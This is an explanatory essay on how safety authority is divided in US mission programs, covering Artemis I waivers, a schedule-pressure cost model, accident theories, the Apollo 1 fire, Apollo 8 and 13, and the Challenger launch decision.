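# Who sets safety requirements in government-directed technology programs: Apollo, Naval Reactors, DARPA and national AI initiatives

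## What safety authority is and how deadlines press on it

A mission program is a government effort to reach a technical goal, usually by a deadline. Safety authority is the power to decide what is safe enough to go ahead. Usually some officials are responsible for meeting the deadline and others hold safety authority, but occasionally one person does both. The US government has run mission programs to land people on the Moon, put reactors in submarines and, lately, speed up artificial intelligence, and it has assigned safety authority in quite different ways.

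A small example is an overdue battery test on Artemis I, an uncrewed test flight to the Moon that NASA was trying to launch in September 2022. The rocket carried a flight termination system, which destroys the vehicle if it veers off course. The US Space Force, whose Eastern Range oversees launches from Florida, required this test of the system every 25 days, according to the Space.com article *NASA targets Sept. 23 for next Artemis 1 launch attempt*. The 25 days ran out on September 6. NASA wanted to launch on September 23 or 27, and doing the test meant hauling the rocket back to its assembly building.

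NASA could not exempt itself, so it asked the range for a waiver, which is formal permission to proceed without meeting a requirement. The range had already extended the limit once, from 20 days to 25, and NASA now wanted about 40, the Washington Examiner reported. NASA (2022) said it was "respecting the range's processes for review of the request" and kept sending the range detailed information. The range agreed to let NASA launch as late as October 2 without recertifying the batteries, according to Behind the Black's *Range gives NASA waiver to launch SLS on September 27th* (2022). The rocket flew in November. The approval doesn't prove that the range was lax, since a 25-day rule may have plenty of margin in it.

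Safety authority consists of five powers, and a program can give each to a different person: writing the requirements, waiving them, verifying compliance, stopping work, and controlling the budget and careers of the safety staff. Verification is independent if the checkers do not report to the program manager, the official answerable for delivering the goal on time and within budget. Whoever holds stop authority, if anyone does, can halt a test, launch or operation without the program manager's consent.

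On Artemis I, the range wrote the battery rule, was the only body that could relax it, and could block the launch. It also controlled the launch calendar and every pad at Kennedy Space Center, as SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Targets Late September For Next Artemis I Launch Attempt* explained. NASA had no say in the pay or promotion of the brigadier general who ran the range.

Control over budgets and careers can weaken the other four powers, even though it seems administrative by comparison. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), on the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, describes NASA programs that bought safety services from the agency's field centers. Under that practice, the board wrote, programs "sustain the very livelihoods of the safety experts hired to oversee them." An inspector in that position may hesitate to object, even with every formal right to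 do so. The question for each program, from Apollo to the recent AI accord, is therefore who held each of the five powers.

### Where the powers can sit

The simplest arrangement leaves all authority, including over safety, with the program manager. The manager knows the system well and can decide quickly, but has also promised to meet a deadline. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the shuttle program controlled schedule, cost, safety, technical requirements and waivers, and judged this "not an effective check and balance."

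An organization can instead give the requirements to a technical authority, a person or office that is responsible for them and alone may change or waive them. The board recommended that NASA create a version of this authority with no responsibility for schedule or cost. Under NASA's directive on managing space flight programs, technical authorities get their funding from outside the program, and the managers of their field center sign their performance appraisals. A request for relief from a requirement must include a rationale and a risk evaluation, and it normally goes to the organization that set the requirement. (NASA calls the relief a "deviation" before the requirement is under formal change control and a "waiver" afterward.) Where human safety is at stake, the people who would take the risk, or someone representing them, must also consent.

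Even so, the program manager keeps some leverage under NASA's rules. The manager concurs in the appointment of the program's engineering authority. If the two disagree, the dispute goes up both chains of command, but the manager may "proceed at risk" in the meantime. The final appeal goes to NASA's administrator, who is responsible for the agency's schedules as well as its safety.

A separate safety office has limited authority because its staff check and advise while someone else owns the requirements. They may also lack the means to do their own analysis. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board described shuttle safety staff who could either rubber-stamp the program's engineering or try to win an argument in committee against a side that "almost always has more information and analytic capability."

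An outside regulator and the program it oversees have no boss in common, or only a distant one. NASA and the Space Force, for example, share only the president. The regulator can refuse approval without worrying what the program manager thinks of it. It also tends to know less about the machine and gains little if the mission succeeds.

Finally, advisory panels may examine and report but cannot require or stop anything. In October 2026, for example, NASA's Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel was about to recommend that Administrator Jared Isaacman re-examine the plans for Artemis IV, a mission to land astronauts on the Moon, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Safety Panel Concerned About Artemis IV, Future Access to LEO* (2026). Isaacman can reject the advice, but a panel like this still has some influence, mainly because ignoring a written warning looks very bad after an accident.

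### Schedule pressure in numbers

Schedule pressure is the burden that a delay places on decision-makers and the effect of that burden on how they judge risk.

In a hypothetical case with invented figures, a program is due to run a test, but one component has missed its inspection. Waiting for the inspection would cost $30 million. Going ahead carries a 2% chance of a failure that would cost $5 billion, and the inspection would remove that chance. The expected loss from going ahead is 2% of $5 billion, or $100 million. That is more than three times the cost of waiting, so the program should wait.

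A program manager with the power to grant waivers might bear the whole cost of a delay but only a fifth of the loss from a failure. Delay comes out of the program's budget and hurts the manager's reputation, while a disaster also harms other agencies, bystanders and whoever has the job next. Even a careful manager who does the arithmetic correctly would then weigh a $20 million share of the expected loss against a $30 million delay and sign the waiver.

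The decision would change if someone else held the waiver power, or if the manager kept it but bore different consequences.

| Who decides | Delay cost they bear | Expected loss they bear | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who counts every cost | $30 million | $100 million | Wait |
| Program manager, a fifth of the loss | $30 million | $20 million | Proceed |
| Program manager, two-fifths of the loss | $30 million | $40 million | Wait |
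| Program manager, half the delay forgiven | $15 million | $20 million | Wait |
| Technical authority, none of the delay, a fifth of the loss | $0 | $20 million | Wait |

Let *D* be the cost of delay, *L* the loss from a failure and *p* the chance of failure, and let *d* and *s* be the decision-maker's shares of the delay and the loss. The decision-maker waits when *s* × *p* × *L* is greater than *d* × *D*, which is when *p* is greater than (*d*/*s*) × (*D*/*L*). Here *D*/*L* is 0.6%, so someone who counts the full delay and the full loss should wait at any risk above 0.6%. The manager bears all of the delay but only a fifth of the loss, so *d*/*s* is 5 and the manager waits only at risks above 3%. The manager will therefore go ahead at risks between 0.6% and 3%, when the right decision is to wait.

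The technical authority in the table's last row reaches the right answer partly by luck. It bears none of the cost of delay, so it would refuse to proceed at any risk of failure above zero. If the chance of failure were 0.1%, the expected loss would be $5 million, well under the cost of waiting, and the program ought to proceed, but the technical authority would still refuse. This is also the usual complaint about outside regulators, and the arithmetic supports it. A decider gets the decision right at every level of risk if it bears equal shares of the cost of delay and the loss from failure, even if both shares are small. Few organizations manage that, so in practice they choose whether to err toward caution or toward risk.

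In *Accidents, Normal*, the sociologist Charles Perrow gives a real example of the same logic. A large reinsurance company found that it could earn more by moving premiums between currencies than by insuring carefully. It hired more traders and cut its property inspectors, and the remaining inspectors were encouraged to sign up overly risky properties. Losses rose, but the trading gains more than covered them, while the public suffered the extra fires and explosions. Perrow calls this the "socialization of risk." One remedy is to make risk-taking expensive for those who do it, which in the terms above means raising *s*.

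The model leaves out a good deal. Most seriously, it assumes the 2% is known, when people often disagree about that number. If the engineers say 2% and the manager says 0.5%, the expected loss on the manager's figure falls to $25 million, and even someone who counted every cost would go ahead. A manager who controls the estimate may hardly need the waiver power, which is one reason independent verification belongs among the five powers.

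Pressure can also distort the estimate of risk. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board wrote that when safety staff depend on a program for resources, cost and schedule pressures can "easily and unintentionally influence safety deliberations." Past success makes this worse because a clean record is tempting to cite when the next waiver comes up, even if it is weak evidence. Ten tests in a row, each with a 2% chance of failure, will all succeed about 82% of the time, so ten successes do little to distinguish a 2% risk from a much smaller one.

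Waiting may also remove only part of the danger. If the inspection cut the risk from 2% to 1.5%, it would save $25 million in expected loss and would not be worth a $30 million delay. Delay can also do harm that doesn't appear in a budget. People die when a vaccine is late, and a late weapon or warning satellite may weaken security. If the harm from waiting came to $150 million, proceeding at a 2% risk would be better. Program managers have an interest in arguing that delay would do more harm than the risk, and sometimes they are right.

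### Two theories of accidents

This assumes that someone could see the danger and choose to wait. Researchers have long disagreed about how true that is of complicated technology, and their dispute centers on two theories.

High reliability theory is the more hopeful of the two. It began at the University of California, Berkeley, in the mid-1980s with Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, whom Karl Weick soon joined, as Roberts recounts in *Advancing Organizational Reliability*. They studied what organizations that do dangerous work for long periods with very few accidents, such as air traffic control and aircraft carriers, have in common. Their answers included technical expertise, constant attention to small problems, a reluctance to accept simple explanations and a habit of deferring to whoever knows the work best. They argued that an organization with these traits can make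 up for ordinary human error and avoid disaster. They were wary of rulebooks, because people on the front line may have to work around a foolish rule to keep things safe. This view supports giving stop authority to people close to the work.

Perrow developed normal accident theory from the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Operators could easily have handled any one of the four failures there, but the failures interacted in a way nobody had foreseen, and about half the core melted. Perrow argued that such accidents are rare but inevitable in systems with two properties. The first is interactive complexity, which means that parts affect each other in ways designers and operators cannot anticipate. The second is tight coupling, which means that processes run fast, in a fixed order and with little slack, so a failure spreads before anyone understands it. Extra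 safety devices may not help, since each one adds complexity. Perrow also saw a dilemma about who should be in charge. Tight coupling calls for central control, because only people at the top can see the whole system, while complexity calls for local control, because only the operators can make sense of odd small failures. It may be impossible to have both. Perrow advised redesigning, shrinking or abandoning systems with enough potential for catastrophe.

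The dispute between the two theories is unresolved, and it isn't clear what evidence would resolve it. In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) point out that Perrow's scheme puts nuclear weapons and aircraft among the most accident-prone systems, yet no nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident and airliners rarely crash. Perrow had conceded that the scheme might be circular, because a rough sense of how often each system fails could shape the judgment of how tightly coupled it is.

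They also criticize the other camp, arguing that air traffic control is safe largely because engineers designed slack into it, with separate sectors and wide gaps between planes. The aircraft carriers in the original studies were on peacetime duty, when crews had many ways to delay or divert a plane. This objection matters a great deal for mission programs because a fixed date limits the freedom to delay.

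The two camps disagree less about deadlines than their names suggest. Perrow called accidents "normal" only when nobody had done anything seriously wrong, and classed the 1986 loss of the shuttle Challenger as an avoidable accident that resulted from large mistakes. Perrow considered avoidable accidents much more common than normal ones, and listed pressure to keep up production as one of three reasons organizations fail to prevent them.

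## Apollo, 1961 to 1972

In May 1961 President Kennedy asked Congress to commit the country to landing a man on the Moon and bringing him home before the decade was out. NASA was less than three years old and had sent one American into space, on a 15-minute flight. For the first six years of the program that followed, Apollo, the people working to meet this public deadline also held nearly all the safety authority. That changed in part after a launch-pad fire killed three astronauts in January 1967.

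### Who decided what was safe before 1967

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the human spaceflight program funded NASA's Office of Reliability and Quality Assurance in the early 1960s, and that the office had disappeared from the organization charts by 1963. After that, contractors and project offices assessed their own risks in what the board called a "loose federation" across three field centers. The Manned Spacecraft Center in Houston was responsible for the spacecraft, the Marshall center in Alabama for the rockets, and Kennedy Space Center in Florida for the launches.

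This looks worse in hindsight than it did then, because NASA had a high reputation for safety engineering. *Where No Man Has Gone Before*, a history of the lunar missions, counts 16 flights by 19 astronauts without a serious mishap before the Apollo 1 fire. Astronauts helped with design and followed their own spacecraft through the factory, but nobody had the job of challenging the program's decisions.

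Power became concentrated in the Office of Manned Space Flight in Washington, which George Mueller took over in September 1963. From that November, the directors of all three centers reported to him. Two NASA engineers, John Disher and Del Tischler, had just warned him that a landing within the decade was unlikely at an acceptable risk. Mueller responded by changing the test plan for the Saturn V, the Moon rocket. Marshall's engineers, under Wernher von Braun, had planned to fly the first stage with dummy upper stages and add live ones on later flights. Mueller told them to fly every stage live, with a spacecraft, on the first launch.

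NASA called this "all-up" testing. It saved several flights, and Mueller also argued that a flight with dummy stages used up an expensive rocket while revealing little about how the real stages behaved together. Von Braun's staff disliked the idea but went along, and the first Saturn V flew almost perfectly in November 1967. Still, Mueller was responsible for the deadline and had rewritten the test requirements to meet it, without needing approval from anyone outside the chain of command.

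Apollo managers also checked contractors' work themselves. North American Aviation was building the Saturn V's second stage and the command module, which carried the crew. Both were behind schedule in the fall of 1965, when Major General Samuel Phillips, who directed Apollo under Mueller, took a team to the company's plant in Downey, California. With him were Joseph Shea, who managed the spacecraft program in Houston, and Eberhard Rees of Marshall. On December 19, Phillips sent the company's president, Leland Atwood, a report that described problems with welding, insulation and propellant tanks. It expressed "little confidence" that the company would meet its commitments on the spacecraft, according to *The Fire That Seared the Spaceport*, a chapter from Benson and Faherty's history of the launch center.

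The review was tough but hardly independent. Phillips, Shea and Rees were all responsible for parts of Apollo, and they had gone to Downey because North American was delaying the program. Phillips returned in April 1966 and told Atwood that the company was moving in the right direction. NASA did not tell Congress about the review.

North American shipped spacecraft 012, the first meant to carry a crew, in August 1966. NASA accepted it with 113 significant engineering orders incomplete. According to NASA's records, participants at the acceptance review judged Velcro and other flammable materials in the cabin unsatisfactory for flight, then closed the item by listing the materials. In October Mueller and the three center directors, sitting as a board, certified the design on condition that the program resolve a long list of open items.

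Some of the most worrying figures were in a readiness report that Shea's office was drafting in January 1967. North American had identified about 1,300 nonmetallic materials in the command module. Of these, 350 met the program's criteria, 300 failed them, and 650 had no status. The company often could not say how much of a material was in the cabin or where it was, and had no plans to check the drawings to find out. The drafters concluded that they could not tell whether they had a serious problem. Shea had not reviewed the draft by the day of the fire.

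### The fire

Mission AS-204, now usually called Apollo 1, was due to launch on February 21, 1967. On January 27 its crew, Virgil "Gus" Grissom, Edward White and Roger Chaffee, boarded at 1 p.m. for a "plugs-out" test, a countdown rehearsal with the spacecraft running on its own power.

The cabin held pure oxygen, as earlier American spacecraft had, because a single gas needs lighter and simpler equipment than a mixture. In orbit the pressure was about 5 pounds per square inch (psi), but on the ground technicians filled the cabin to 16.7 psi, slightly above the 14.7 psi of the air outside. Oxygen accounts for about 3 psi of ordinary air, so the crew sat in more than five times the usual concentration. Many materials that barely burn in air burn violently in those conditions.

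The cabin contained about 70 pounds of flammable nylon netting, foam and Velcro, including items present only for the ground test. The program had rules about which materials engineers could use but none about where to put them, and the materials formed unbroken paths along which a flame could travel.

The inner hatch opened inward and had an area of 1,200 square inches, so each psi of cabin pressure above the outside pressure held it shut with 1,200 pounds of force. At the test's normal pressure, the force was about 2,400 pounds, and the crew could not open the hatch until they had vented the cabin, which took about 18 seconds. Opening all the hatches and getting out took at least 90 seconds.

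NASA's designers had rejected a quick-opening hatch because it might open by accident in space. Grissom's Mercury capsule had sunk in 1961 after its hatch blew off in the water. The designers had also left out a fire extinguisher because some types give off toxic fumes. Both decisions were reasoned, but they rested on the designers' belief that they had removed every source of ignition.

According to NASA's inquiry, the Apollo 204 Review Board (1967), communications trouble had held up the countdown since 5:40 p.m. At 6:30:55 the spacecraft's power flickered, most likely because of an electric arc in wiring near the floor on Grissom's side. About ten seconds later an astronaut reported a fire. Within another 15 seconds the pressure had reached at least 29 psi and the cabin burst. At that pressure the force on the hatch was roughly 17,000 pounds. Even without a fire, the normal vent would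 have taken longer to relieve the cabin pressure than the cabin took to burst.

The crew died from breathing toxic gases. Technicians, working by touch in thick smoke, took about five minutes to open the hatches. They feared the heat would set off the solid-fuel escape rocket above them. The first firefighters arrived after almost nine minutes and the first doctor after about 12.

### Who could have called the test hazardous

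NASA had not classed the test as hazardous, mainly because the rocket held no fuel. At Kennedy, hazardous operations included work with propellants, high-pressure tanks and live pyrotechnics, as well as runs in the altitude chamber. NASA's rules there required the safety office to approve any hazardous operation. A hazardous classification would also have brought emergency crews to the pad.

The Kennedy Space Center safety office had reviewed the plugs-out procedure once, for spacecraft 009, which flew without a crew in 1966. Its staff found the test non-hazardous. After that, the contractor had to submit the same type of procedure again only if a change made it hazardous.

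In October 1966, planners added an emergency exit drill for the crew to the end of the plugs-out test. To make the drill realistic, they decided to close the hatch normally and run the test on oxygen. A panel of the Apollo 204 Review Board noted that NASA had never before combined the two. North American wrote the new procedure and Kennedy's spacecraft operations directorate approved it, but the safety office never received it.

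Several people could therefore have reclassified the test or forced someone to do so. North American's engineers could have marked it hazardous, as could John Williams, who ran spacecraft operations at Kennedy, or any manager above him. The safety office could have asked to see the procedure, but it had no routine way of learning that the test had changed. The astronauts could refuse to board a spacecraft they thought unsafe. Frank Borman, an astronaut who sat on the review board, told Congress that none of them had seriously considered a fire.

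It isn't clear that the label would have saved the crew. A trained rescue team was waiting at the fire station to join the drill later that evening. It could remove all three hatches in 70 seconds under ideal conditions, with a vented cabin and clear air, but the astronauts probably lost consciousness within half a minute or so. The better argument for the label is that somebody outside the test team would have had to read the procedure and might have asked about the oxygen.

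Information about the hazard was available before the fire. In 1964 Emmanuel Roth surveyed cabin atmospheres for NASA and warned against combustible materials in pure oxygen. The same year Frank Hendel, a scientist at North American, which built the spacecraft, wrote that the fire hazard was "especially great on the launching pad." In September 1966 Hilliard Paige of General Electric warned Shea about spacecraft fires on the ground (Brooks, Grimwood and Swenson, *Chariots for Apollo*, 1979). Three weeks before the fire Charles Berry, the astronauts' chief doctor, complained that it was hard to remove hazardous materials from the spacecraft. Shea was in a position to act on Paige's warning, but he was also the person trying to get the spacecraft finished.

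### NASA investigates itself

James Webb, NASA's administrator, ordered the inquiry into the Apollo 1 fire within hours. Robert Seamans, Webb's deputy, chose the members and could remove them, and Webb had to approve the report before its release. Six of the final eight members worked for NASA, and the other two came from the Air Force and the Bureau of Mines. An engineer from North American left after a few days, as did Franklin Long of Cornell University, the only member from outside government and industry.

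Newspapers and some members of Congress objected that NASA was investigating itself, and the objection had some merit. Williams, whose directorate had approved the test procedure, was on the board and oversaw the panel that reviewed test procedures. George White, another member, was responsible for reliability and quality in the Apollo program office. Webb replied, also correctly, that only people who knew Apollo could investigate it properly and quickly.

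The review board called the test conditions "extremely hazardous" and found that every organization responsible for the test had failed to recognize this. It criticized the wiring, the leaking coolant pipes and the workmanship, and its investigators found a wrench socket left in the spacecraft. It also found that NASA and the contractor had not completed or signed the list of conditions to satisfy before the test. They had agreed orally to go ahead, which was in effect a waiver without any written reasoning that others could challenge.

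The board said less about management. It concluded that the Apollo team had neglected "certain mundane but equally vital questions of crew safety," and it recommended clearer responsibilities among the centers and the contractor. It did not examine who should hold safety authority or whether the program should have an outside check. Having NASA investigate itself probably did the most harm here. Its engineers were willing to criticize the wiring, but a board that reported to the administrator was poorly placed to question his organization.

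Congress had agreed to wait for the board before holding full hearings. In *Apollo 204 Accident* (1968), the Senate Committee on Aeronautical and Space Sciences judged the board's inquiry thorough and objective, citing its criticisms of NASA as evidence. The committee blamed the fire on overconfidence. It wrote that years of safe testing with pure oxygen had led to complacency, and that it could find no other explanation for why hundreds of trained people had missed the danger.

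The senators were much angrier about the Phillips review. When Senator Walter Mondale asked about it in February 1967, NASA officials replied that they knew of no such report. After it leaked, they argued that it was only a set of notes. Mondale pointed out that the document was described as a report ten times in its own text. NASA testified that the problems Phillips found had nothing to do with the fire, and the committee repeated this. Senators Edward Brooke and Charles Percy were less sure, noting that spacecraft 012 had been on the production line while Phillips's team was inspecting the plant and that some of the team's criticisms resembled the review board's.

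### Whether the deadline was to blame

Many critics thought the deadline was obviously to blame. The *New York Times* attacked the "technically senseless" dedication to landing by 1970, and Senator William Fulbright called the goal inflexible and meaningless.

Good evidence supports this view. Test teams at Kennedy worked around the clock from the spacecraft's arrival in August, with only Christmas and New Year's Day off. On the evening before the test, staff received a 209-page revision of the procedure, too late to learn it properly, although the board found that this did not contribute to the accident. The most telling evidence came from Webb, who told the Senate committee in November 1967 that the redesigned spacecraft included improvements based on knowledge NASA had before the fire but could not use "without major change in the whole schedule." His example was the removal of combustible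 material.

The managers did accept delays when they knew something was wrong. They revised the schedule twice in late 1966 and replaced the environmental control unit, which supplied the crew's oxygen and cooling, more than once. By early January 1967 the work was six days ahead of the latest plan. NASA had also run pure-oxygen tests on the pad since Alan Shepard's flight in 1961, before Kennedy set the deadline. Kurt Debus, Kennedy Space Center's director, told Congress that people there had considered the possibility of fire but had "no concept of the possible viciousness of this fire."

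The deadline seems to explain why the cabin contained combustible material better than it explains why nobody classified the test as hazardous. Removing the material would have meant months of delay, and by Webb's account the schedule ruled that out. Classifying the test as hazardous would have required only some paperwork and a few emergency crews on standby, which a manager could easily have arranged even under heavy schedule pressure. Nobody did so because nobody thought there was a risk to reduce. Better incentives would therefore not have helped much, but a reviewer who estimated the risk differently might have.

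The senators defended the deadline as a management tool, arguing that without one the program would take ever more time and money. They also wrote that safety must come first "even at the expense of target dates." Brooke and Percy wanted this put more strongly. They considered the date "more incentive than directive" and thought a landing in the 1970s would not be a disaster.

### What changed in 1967

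NASA's most direct fix was to classify every test in pure oxygen as hazardous, which at Kennedy automatically made such tests subject to the safety office's approval. The plugs-out test had escaped that requirement because it was not classified as hazardous. Test conductors at Kennedy also had to send the safety office every change in procedure. The office's place in the organization had not been the main problem before the fire, since it already reported to Debus, but Benson and Faherty found no written reports from it to him in 1966.

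NASA also set up flight safety offices at headquarters and the field centers, outside the program offices, to review design, manufacturing, testing and flight. It hired Jerome Lederer, founder of the Flight Safety Foundation, to lead the effort in Washington. Lederer preferred the term "risk management" because he believed nobody could make spaceflight safe. His office did not answer to Phillips, but it was part of Mueller's organization. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board later pointed out that NASA's safety offices still depended on money from the programs they oversaw.

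Congress wanted advice from further outside and created the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel in NASA's 1968 authorization act. The administrator appoints its members, of whom there can be at most nine, including no more than four NASA employees. The law required the panel to review safety studies and operations plans "referred to it," and to advise the administrator on hazards and on whether safety standards were adequate. Its advice was not binding and it relied on NASA for staff, but no program manager could abolish it because it was established by law.

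Some of the new verification was not fully independent. NASA paid Boeing, which built the Saturn V's first stage, $73 million in one year to help integrate and evaluate the whole of Apollo, so part of the company was checking another part's work. Boeing sent 771 people to Kennedy alone. Many at Kennedy considered the contract a public relations exercise, but Boeing's staff found some dangerous mistakes, such as wrongly color-coded propellant and gas lines.

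The change that most affected the spacecraft day to day came from inside the program. George Low replaced Shea as spacecraft manager in April 1967, and in June he set up a configuration control board, a committee that had to approve every proposed design change. The board met on Fridays, and its members included Maxime Faget, who ran engineering in Houston, Christopher Kraft, who ran flight operations, and Donald "Deke" Slayton, who represented the astronauts. *Chariots for Apollo* describes how the members argued and Low then made the decisions alone.

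By Low's count, the board met 90 times between June 1967 and July 1969. It considered 1,697 changes, about 19 a meeting, and approved 1,341, or 79%. The 356 rejections matter because a modification, even one meant to improve safety, can easily cause trouble elsewhere in a spacecraft. The board gave the people who would have to operate or fly the spacecraft a chance to object before a change was made.

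Low was both the program manager and, for the spacecraft, the technical authority. On paper this arrangement was the most likely to fail, but three things made it work better than it might have. Faget, Kraft and Slayton ran their own departments with their own engineers and answered to Robert Gilruth, the Houston center's director, so Low could overrule them but could not end their careers. Low also explained each decision in front of whoever liked it least. Finally, Shea had lost the manager's job over the fire, which made the personal consequences of a failure clear.

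| Who | Answered to | What they could stop |
|---|---|---|
| Lederer's office | Mueller | Nothing on its own authority |
| Kennedy's safety office | Debus | Hazardous tests and changes to test procedures |
| Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel | NASA's administrator | Nothing |
| Low, with the control board | Phillips and Gilruth | Changes to the spacecraft |
| Mueller | NASA's administrator | Any Apollo flight |
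| The astronauts | Slayton | Their own participation |

Engineers also replaced the old set of hatches with a single hatch that opened outward in a few seconds. They ran more than 3,000 tests on over 500 materials and replaced nylon with a fireproof glass-fiber cloth. On the launch pad, the cabin now held 60% oxygen and 40% nitrogen. Mueller later estimated that the fire directly cost $410 million and delayed the first crewed flight by about 18 months.

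### Sending Apollo 8 to the Moon

In November 1967 NASA planned to fly the Saturn V three times without a crew before putting anyone on it. The first flight went well that month, but the second, Apollo 6, had problems in all three stages. Soon after liftoff on April 4, 1968, lengthwise shaking in the first stage, which engineers call "pogo," became strong enough to endanger a crew. Two of the second stage's five engines shut down early. The third stage's engine, which had to restart in orbit to send a spacecraft to the Moon, failed to restart.

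Engineers at Marshall and its contractors traced the engine trouble to small fuel lines that fed the igniters. The lines had passed every test on the ground, where air froze onto them and damped their vibration. When the engineers repeated the tests in a vacuum, the lines broke. Crossed wires had also shut down a healthy engine instead of the faulty one. The engineers redesigned the lines and used pockets of helium in the first stage's plumbing to absorb the shaking. In late April NASA decided to drop the third uncrewed flight and, if the repairs passed their ground tests, to put a crew on the next Saturn V.

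That mission was supposed to stay near the Earth and test the lunar module, the craft that would land on the Moon, but the module was running months late. On August 9 Low suggested to Gilruth, Kraft and Slayton that they leave it behind and send the crew into orbit around the Moon. That afternoon the four of them flew to Alabama to discuss the idea with von Braun, Debus and Phillips. After the meeting, everyone looked for reasons not to do it.

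They met again in Washington on August 14, with Thomas Paine, NASA's deputy administrator. Paine reminded them that they had only recently been unsure about putting a crew on this rocket at all, then asked for each person's opinion. All were in favor. Von Braun thought that once they had decided to put people on the rocket, it hardly mattered how far they went. Slayton argued that this was the only chance of reaching the Moon before the end of 1969. Mueller and Webb, who were at a conference in Vienna, took more persuading. Webb was shocked at first but let the planning go ahead, provided that NASA made no public commitment until Apollo 7 had flown.

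Many people could have said no to the flight. Kraft could have reported that mission control would not be ready, von Braun could have refused to vouch for the rocket, and Borman could have turned down the command when Slayton offered it. Gilruth, Mueller and the administrator could each have ended the discussion. All of them except the crew had helped set the schedule or were responsible for meeting it. Lederer and the advisory panel could advise, but the decision did not require their consent.

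Schedule pressure was strong and quite open. The end of the decade was 16 months away, and American intelligence reports suggested that the Soviet Union might soon send people around the Moon. Safety was also an argument for the new plan. In June 1967 Kraft had warned Low that NASA should not attempt a landing on the first flight beyond the Earth's vicinity, because crews and controllers first needed to learn about navigation, communications and temperature control that far from Earth. The new plan provided that experience.

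Flying without the lunar module also removed a margin of safety. The module had its own engine and oxygen supply, and without it the crew would have only one engine to get them out of lunar orbit. If that engine failed, they would die there. NASA therefore made the mission depend on the results of Apollo 7, the first crewed flight of the redesigned spacecraft, which spent 11 days in Earth orbit in October 1968. Its crew successfully fired the same type of engine eight times. NASA then reviewed the results with its own managers and executives from the main contractors. Paine, by then acting administrator, approved the flight on November 11.

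Lederer said in a speech three days before the launch that Apollo 8 had 5.6 million parts, so even 99.9% reliability would mean 5,600 defects. The crew orbited the Moon ten times on Christmas Eve and returned safely.

The decision was more careful than the one to run the plugs-out test. This time people looked for hazards, named the ones they found and made their approval conditional on particular tests. But the program's managers still held safety authority, much as before.

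### Safety offices or engineering control

NASA landed six crews on the Moon between 1969 and 1972, and no astronaut died on an Apollo mission after the Apollo 1 fire. Eleven crewed missions are too few to be strong evidence that the reforms were responsible. If each mission had carried a 10% chance of a fatal accident, all 11 crews would still have survived about 31% of the time.

The reforms also coincided with other changes that could explain the improvement. North American had designed a better version of the spacecraft before the fire. The delay gave everyone else time to catch up, including the builders of the lunar module and the Saturn V. For a couple of years, remembering the fire probably made people more careful than any office could.

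Even so, the evidence suggests that engineering control inside the program was the larger influence. Engineers removed the flammable materials and rebuilt the hatch, and Low's board kept later changes from introducing new dangers. The people who questioned the Apollo 8 plan were those who would have to carry it out. The headquarters safety office and the advisory panel could not stop anything, and it is hard to find a major Apollo decision that either of them reversed. The best case for independent safety staff is at Kennedy, where the new definition of a hazardous test gave the safety office a veto over the kind of test that had killed the crew. Such offices may have achieved more than the record shows, because accidents that are prevented leave few traces.

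Engineering control also had limits. In April 1970 an oxygen tank exploded on Apollo 13's way to the Moon, and the crew survived by using the lunar module as a lifeboat. The Apollo 13 Review Board (1970), which again consisted mostly of NASA officials, traced the explosion to a missed requirement. In 1965 North American had told the tank's maker, Beech Aircraft, to design the heaters for 65 volts instead of the 28 originally specified. Nobody replaced the heaters' safety switches, which could handle only the lower voltage. During work on the pad in March 1970, the switches fused shut, and the heaters overheated and damaged the wiring inside the tank.

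Beech, North American and NASA had all missed the mismatch for five years. Low's board was unlikely to catch it, because the board reviewed proposed changes, and this was a change someone had forgotten to make two years before the board existed. Finding it would have taken someone with the time and authority to check old requirements against the hardware. The new safety offices could have done this, but they had few engineers of their own, and the human spaceflight program still funded them when NASA turned to the space shuttle.

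## The space shuttle and NASA's technical authority

When the space shuttle first flew in April 1981, NASA still checked safety much as it had at the end of Apollo, and safety staff got most of their funding from the programs they oversaw. Over the next 22 years, NASA lost two shuttles and 14 astronauts. Before each loss, engineers had asked for more caution, and managers with a schedule to keep had turned them down.

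### Challenger

In 1986 NASA's chief engineer was responsible for safety across the agency but had only two employees working on it, each of whom spent less than a quarter of their time on it, according to the Los Angeles Times (1986). At the Marshall center, which managed the shuttle's solid-fuel boosters, the head of quality assurance reported to the official in charge of developing shuttle hardware.

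The contractor Morton Thiokol built the boosters in segments, with joints sealed by rubber O-rings. Its engineers had worried for years that hot gas was eroding the rings, and that cold made the problem worse. On the evening of January 27, 1986, with freezing weather forecast for Challenger's launch the next morning, they told Marshall by teleconference that NASA should not launch with the rings colder than 53°F, the lowest ring temperature on any earlier flight. Marshall's managers replied that the data showed no clear link between cold and damage. Thiokol's executives asked for a break, overruled their engineers and recommended launching.

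Normally a contractor had to convince Marshall that its booster was ready. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, later testified that this time the company felt it had to prove the booster was not ready, and could not do so. With so few cold launches to study, Thiokol could not have proved that the seals would work in the cold either, so under the usual rule Challenger would have stayed on the ground. It broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, and all seven astronauts died.

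President Reagan appointed a commission under William Rogers, a former secretary of state, to investigate. According to its *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*, the members heard many hours of testimony before realizing that no witness had mentioned NASA's safety staff. Nobody had thought to invite a safety engineer to the teleconference, and the countdown team did not include one. The commission believed that an effective safety organization could have prevented the accident. That may be optimistic, since a safety engineer on the call would have had the same sparse data as everyone else, but the engineer could at least have asked why Thiokol had to prove that launching was dangerous.

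### How erosion became normal

The sociologist Diane Vaughan argued in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that Marshall's managers had followed NASA's procedures and sincerely thought the risk acceptable. Many people had concluded instead that the managers knowingly gambled with the crew's lives to stay on schedule.

The design did not allow for any erosion of the O-rings. When erosion first appeared, engineers studied it, calculated that the rings still had a margin of safety and recommended flying. The next case seemed less alarming because it fell within the limits they had just accepted, and each safe landing made the calculation seem more reliable. Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance." In the year before the accident, seven of nine flights had O-ring erosion, and it had become "a routine signal, not a warning sign," Vaughan testified in 2003, as Spaceflight Now reported.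 Poor communication between the layers of NASA's administration, which Vaughan called "structural secrecy," made the problem worse.

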